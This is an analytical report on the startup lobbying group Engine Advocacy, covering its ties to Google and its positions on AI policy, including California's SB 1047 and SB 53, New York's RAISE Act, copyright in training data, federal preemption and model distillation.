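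Large buyers gain from the same rule because they get staff and technology, and sometimes remove a competitor. The platform in the example might offer the extra $20 million because the startup would otherwise take some of its customers. The founders would be better off, but customers would lose an alternative, and other startups would face a stronger incumbent. The Intercept cites John Haltiwanger, an economist at the University of Maryland, who blamed a 13-year decline in technology startups on large companies' "defensive innovation." Founders who hope to sell to Google and founders who hope to beat it may want opposite merger laws, and research built around acquisitions will tend to draw more on the first group.

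Engine could have reached its view without any pressure from Google, because many founders and most of its investor advisers would hold that view anyway. Google can also choose to fund groups that already agree with it. To show control, critics would need evidence such as a message asking Engine to change its position, or a pattern of Engine dropping issues after a donor objected. The 2018 report contains neither. Its charge that Engine neglected startups' access to large companies' platforms is more serious than most of the personal connections it lists, because startups and Google have opposed interests there. But Engine's silence on an issue is also weak evidence, because a staff of six has to leave many subjects alone.

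Google's money can still affect the debate without changing anyone's mind at Engine. It helps pay for staff, research and trips to Washington for a group whose views on acquisitions and Section 230 suit the company. Founders who want Google broken up need other funding for the same kind of advocacy.

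## How did AI come onto Engine's agenda, and what has Engine argued?

In her letter for the 2023 annual report, Tummarello explained why Engine had begun to treat AI as a separate policy issue. She wrote that startups in Engine's network had developed and used AI for as long as Engine had existed, "often in innocuous and behind-the-scenes ways," and that Engine had dealt with it as part of its work on privacy, copyright and liability. Then generative AI, which produces text and images, caught the attention of the public and lawmakers. She thought the debate now centered on a few uses of AI and on proposals with "sweeping impacts," so Engine would put more effort into AI policy.

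Engine's earlier work supports her account. In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, Engine told the US Patent and Trademark Office that AI developers should be able to train on copyrighted material. It also profiled startup founders in 2020 and 2021, including those of BeeHero, which uses AI to monitor the health of bees, and ConciergeBot, which makes a chatbot for vacation rentals. Neither company has much in common with the developers that worried lawmakers in 2023. Since then, Engine has spent much of its time trying to keep rules meant for OpenAI or Google from hurting companies like these.

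### First steps

In June 2023 Engine joined other technology and small-business groups in a letter to the leaders of Congress. In July it sent the White House science office the *Comments of Engine Advocacy and the Center for American Entrepreneurship* (2023). On September 8 Min Jun Jung and Nathan Lindfors published a policy post on Engine's blog. Engine later cited the post for the point that startups get better and cheaper models when several companies compete to develop them.

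That point underlies most of what Engine has argued since. Few startups train a large model from scratch. According to Engine, most adapt a foundation model (a general-purpose model that someone else has trained) to their product. They either license it from a leading developer or download an open-source one.

In comments to the Commerce Department on March 27, 2024, Engine (2024) focused on open-source AI. It cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as saying that some AI startups spend more than 80 percent of the capital they raise on computing power. Engine argued that open models spare startups the most expensive part of the work. It asked the government to regulate how people use AI and to treat open and closed models alike. It also wrote that closed systems are "not a panacea for security" and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in open ones.

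The comments leave out the main security objection to open models. A company that runs a closed model can block a user or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy and train the safeguards out of it. This is a reason to treat the most capable open models differently, though it doesn't refute Engine's case on costs.

### The letter against SB 1047

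SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, addressed the risk that AI models might help cause a catastrophe, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million in damage. It applied only to models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Developers would have had to assess a model's risks before releasing it. A company that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further for its own purposes, would have taken on the same duties only if it spent more than $10 million doing so.

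On August 6, 2024, Engine (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. Lindfors, by then Engine's policy director, signed the letter. Tummarello does not seem to have commented publicly on SB 1047 under her own name.

Engine first objected to requiring a safety determination before training. It argued that a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so certifying its safety would be "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst." This is a fair criticism of the bill's early versions. The version the legislature passed at the end of August required developers to have three things before training: a written safety plan, protection against theft and a means of shutting the model down. The risk assessment came before release, when the developer would have a model to test.

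The letter also objected to holding developers liable "rather than" the people who misuse their models. Engine defends Section 230 with a similar argument, but a review site only carries what a customer wrote, while an AI model produces the answer. Its developer may also be the only company able to check it for dangerous abilities in advance. The final bill required developers to take "reasonable care," not to guarantee safety. Only the state attorney general could seek penalties, and only once a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is $10 million for a model at the threshold.

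Engine had a better case on open-source models. Under the bill, a startup that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have had no duties, because the original developer remained responsible for the modified copy. A company that had published its weights would have been responsible for changes it could not see or prevent, and might have kept its next model closed. Startups using its models would have been hurt by that decision, even though the bill did not regulate them. Engine's letter includes no estimate of how likely this was.

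Wiener usually answered worries about startups by pointing to the cost thresholds. According to Fortune (2024), he stressed that the $100 million and $10 million figures would exempt most smaller startups. Engine replied that this ignored "the forward march of technology" because computing would get cheaper and thresholds that looked high in 2024 would not protect startups for long.

That misstates how the floor worked. The bill covered only models that passed both tests, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the law. If the cost of 10^26 operations fell from $100 million to $50 million over a few years, a training run of that size would become exempt. The bill also raised the dollar figure with inflation. At $55,000 a month, Engine's average seed-stage startup would need more than 150 years to spend $100 million. A few heavily funded AI startups could reach that sum, but they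 are not the small companies whose budgets Engine usually cites.

Engine also worried that officials would move SB 1047's thresholds. It compared this risk to the federal income tax, which at first reached few people. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but the $100 million floor was in the statute, so only the legislature could have lowered it. But a future legislature can tighten any law, so this isn't much of an objection to SB 1047 in particular.

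Computing thresholds can become outdated, though not in the way Engine expected. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, a frontier model might require fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 1047's original test would have missed such a model without covering any more startups. Engine criticized the agency's power to revise the threshold, but the agency could have used that power to correct this problem.

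Engine liked one part of the bill: CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would have given startups and researchers access to the computing power they find hardest to afford. Engine wanted California to create it through a separate bill, without the safety rules. The letter closed by asking for national standards instead of a "patchwork." Wiener's usual answer to that argument was that he would support a federal law, but Congress was slow to regulate technology and California had a responsibility to act in the meantime.

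### The joint letter and the veto

After the bill passed, Engine and seven other organizations asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Their letter, published by the technology trade group NetChoice (2024), is blunter than Engine's own. The groups acknowledged that the sponsors had made amendments in good faith but called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical," because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Only organizations signed the letter, so its wording cannot be attributed to Tummarello or Lindfors personally.

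The lack of a past catastrophe is weak evidence here, since the bill aimed to prevent the first one. The letter also cites research finding that language models can't learn new skills independently and so "pose no existential threat to humanity," but a person who wants help with a weapon doesn't need a model that learns by itself. The letter's point about the cost test is more practical. The test relied on the "average market prices of cloud compute," but large customers negotiate discounts, so a developer spending close to $100 million might not have known whether the law applied.

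Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. A year later, Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) attributed the veto to concerns like Engine's own, including the effect on startups that use foundation models. That is only partly right. Newsom did complain, as Engine had, that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he also warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones. A law based on that concern could reach many more startups than SB 1047 would have.

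Nothing shows that Engine's letters changed the outcome. Fortune (2024) listed large technology companies, venture capitalists, startups and open-source groups among the bill's critics, along with the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. Eight members of California's congressional delegation had also written to Newsom. Not all startups agreed with Engine. Another Fortune (2024) article reported that the bill's supporters included several AI startups and Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

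### New York's RAISE Act and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their advice and mainly requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The committee added a $100 million annual revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups," and the final law set the threshold for its heaviest duties at $500 million.

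Engine expected SB 53 to add cost and uncertainty, but less than SB 1047 would have. Its post did not mention that the bill revived CalCompute, which Senator Scott Wiener's office presented as a resource for startups and researchers. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

Engine was harsher about New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. While the bill was before the legislature, Engine signed a coalition letter against it, which the R Street Institute reproduced in *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Four of the other signatories had also signed the California veto letter. On August 13, 2025, after the bill passed, Engine asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. Engine argued in *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025) that developers would restrict their models, especially open-source ones, if the law held them responsible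 for what users did.

The bill was narrower than that. It counted harm caused by a third party against a developer only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented it. Lawyers could still argue for years about what was foreseeable, which is a real drawback, but the person who misused the model remained responsible.

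In December 2025, Hochul proposed rewriting the bill along the lines of SB 53, as AI companies and startups had urged, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the bill that month instead of vetoing it, on the understanding that the legislature would adopt her changes. Engine had anticipated this in September, noting that New York governors can sign a bill while asking for amendments.

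Illinois passed a similar law in 2026, with compulsory outside audits from 2028. This left several of the main AI states with roughly the same rules. Engine objects to differing state laws, but it also criticized this shared template, writing in its June 2026 post *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that it "may suit the largest developers but should worry everyone else." Engine therefore objects mostly to what these laws require, and uniformity matters less to it here than in the privacy debate.

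### Copyright and training data

Tummarello submitted Engine's main filing on AI and copyright, dated October 30, 2023, to the US Copyright Office. In it, Engine (2023) argued that training a model on copyrighted works should not count as infringement. If it did, Engine argued, courts should treat it as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Engine preferred the first answer because the legal costs of a fair-use case can bankrupt a startup even if it wins.

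In the filing, Engine argued that licensing would not work, citing an estimate for Google Books that finding and negotiating with the owners of 8.4 million books, at $200 each, would cost about $1.7 billion before royalties. Engine also argued that large companies own large amounts of data and can bargain for more, while startups have to look elsewhere. Its warning of damages of $150,000 per work "as a matter of course" is misleading, because that is the maximum for willful infringement and the ordinary range is $750 to $30,000. But even the lower figures could bankrupt a startup with thousands of works in its dataset.

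Engine's argument about the market for the original works was less convincing. It wrote that an AI system doesn't sell or publish the works it learned from, so training can't hurt their sales. Authors and newspapers are more worried that the finished model will produce substitutes for their work. In a 2025 case against Meta, one of the first federal judges to rule on generative AI training took that worry seriously, though he found for Meta on the evidence before him.

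The same disagreement arose over AB 412, a California bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the bill would make developers document copyrighted material in their training data and give copyright owners a way to check for their work. Engine's *AI innovators need clarity, not uncertainty and legal threats* (May 2025) called it "unworkable for startups," because developers train on large mixed datasets and often can't tell who owns what. Engine repeated the objection in a 2026 letter to a state senate committee. Its June post said the bill covered "all copyrighted content," but its summary of the letter refers only to works with registered copyright holders, which are far fewer.

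EFF, Tummarello's former employer, also opposed the bill. It wrote on June 1 that the burden would entrench larger companies, and that copyright owners could already sue and had filed more than 100 lawsuits (EFF, 2026). But an owner can hardly decide whether to sue if she doesn't know whether a company used her work, and the bill would have helped her find out. On August 3 the bill went to the Senate's suspense file, where a committee holds costly bills before deciding which may proceed, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*.

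In late October or early November 2026, Engine filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the copyright litigation involving OpenAI. Engine stressed that the outcome would affect startups, even though the parties include some of the largest AI companies and copyright owners. The litigation is probably the group of cases that includes The New York Times's lawsuit. The federal government had sided with OpenAI in the Times case in September, calling AI training "extraordinarily" transformative, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

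### Overriding state AI laws

Engine now applies its patchwork argument to AI as well as privacy. In a June 2026 post, it counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states that year, though most bills never become law. Lawmakers introduced close to 100 bills on chatbots, and at least a dozen passed. That is still a lot of laws for a small company whose product talks to customers. Engine says a Tennessee law makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to do things as ordinary as simulating human conversation, and lets individuals sue for $150,000. Laws like this support Engine's case better than the frontier laws do, because they apply to startups directly.

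Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to stop states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. A second attempt, attached to the annual defense bill, also failed. Opponents included the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, which argued in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that if Congress overrides state laws before passing its own, people lose the protections they have and get nothing in return.

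Engine partly accepts this. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws. Engine welcomed the idea in *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress*, especially a ban on penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct, but wrote that preemption would probably have to come with a "robust—but balanced" federal rulebook. It has said much less about what that rulebook should require of frontier developers. According to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), it would be "incredibly hard" for Congress to pass anything like the plan, even with Republicans in control.

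Engine does not support every way of overriding state laws. In August 2026 it objected to a draft policy under which the Federal Trade Commission could treat a company's compliance with a state AI law as a violation of federal consumer protection law. A startup might then have to break one law to obey the other. Engine called this an "untenable position" and said it would undermine the national uniformity the policy was supposed to create.

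### Access to models, and catastrophic risk

In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models over alleged security risks, and Anthropic took them offline for almost three weeks. A startup that has built its product on one model may have nothing to sell if that model is suddenly withdrawn. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close in performance to the leading American ones, and published its weights. Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. At the end of July, in *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, Engine asked for a predictable process with responses in proportion to the risk.

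A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling one of Anthropic's models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher." Engine's *AI Essentials*, a post from late August, gives the example of a teacher that assigns the next word a 50 percent chance of being "flower," 40 percent "tree" and 10 percent "house." The student learns to match all three figures, which contain more information than the single right answer, including that "flower" and "tree" are more alike than either is to "house." Startups use distillation to make small, cheap models for tasks such as reading contracts.

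Engine opposed a ban on distillation but agreed that large-scale covert copying of a competitor's model "warrants scrutiny." It suggested a law that would let AI companies share information about suspected copying. Such a law would help large developers, including Google, which funds Engine. Engine's defense of open models is less convenient for them, because startups that can download a good model have less reason to pay for a closed one.

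Engine has consistently been vague about catastrophic risk. In its own letter on SB 1047, it argued about costs, incentives and thresholds but never discussed whether an advanced model could help kill large numbers of people. In March 2026 it supported giving agencies the resources to evaluate models for national security risks. In its July post, it granted that the safety and security concerns behind the government's recent actions "have merit." The joint letter had described harms as "entirely theoretical," though it addressed different concerns. In these documents Engine doesn't say how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, or what a developer should have to do if it finds that its model could help cause one. Engine prefers to punish misuse, but punishment may come too late if the misuse is a biological attack.
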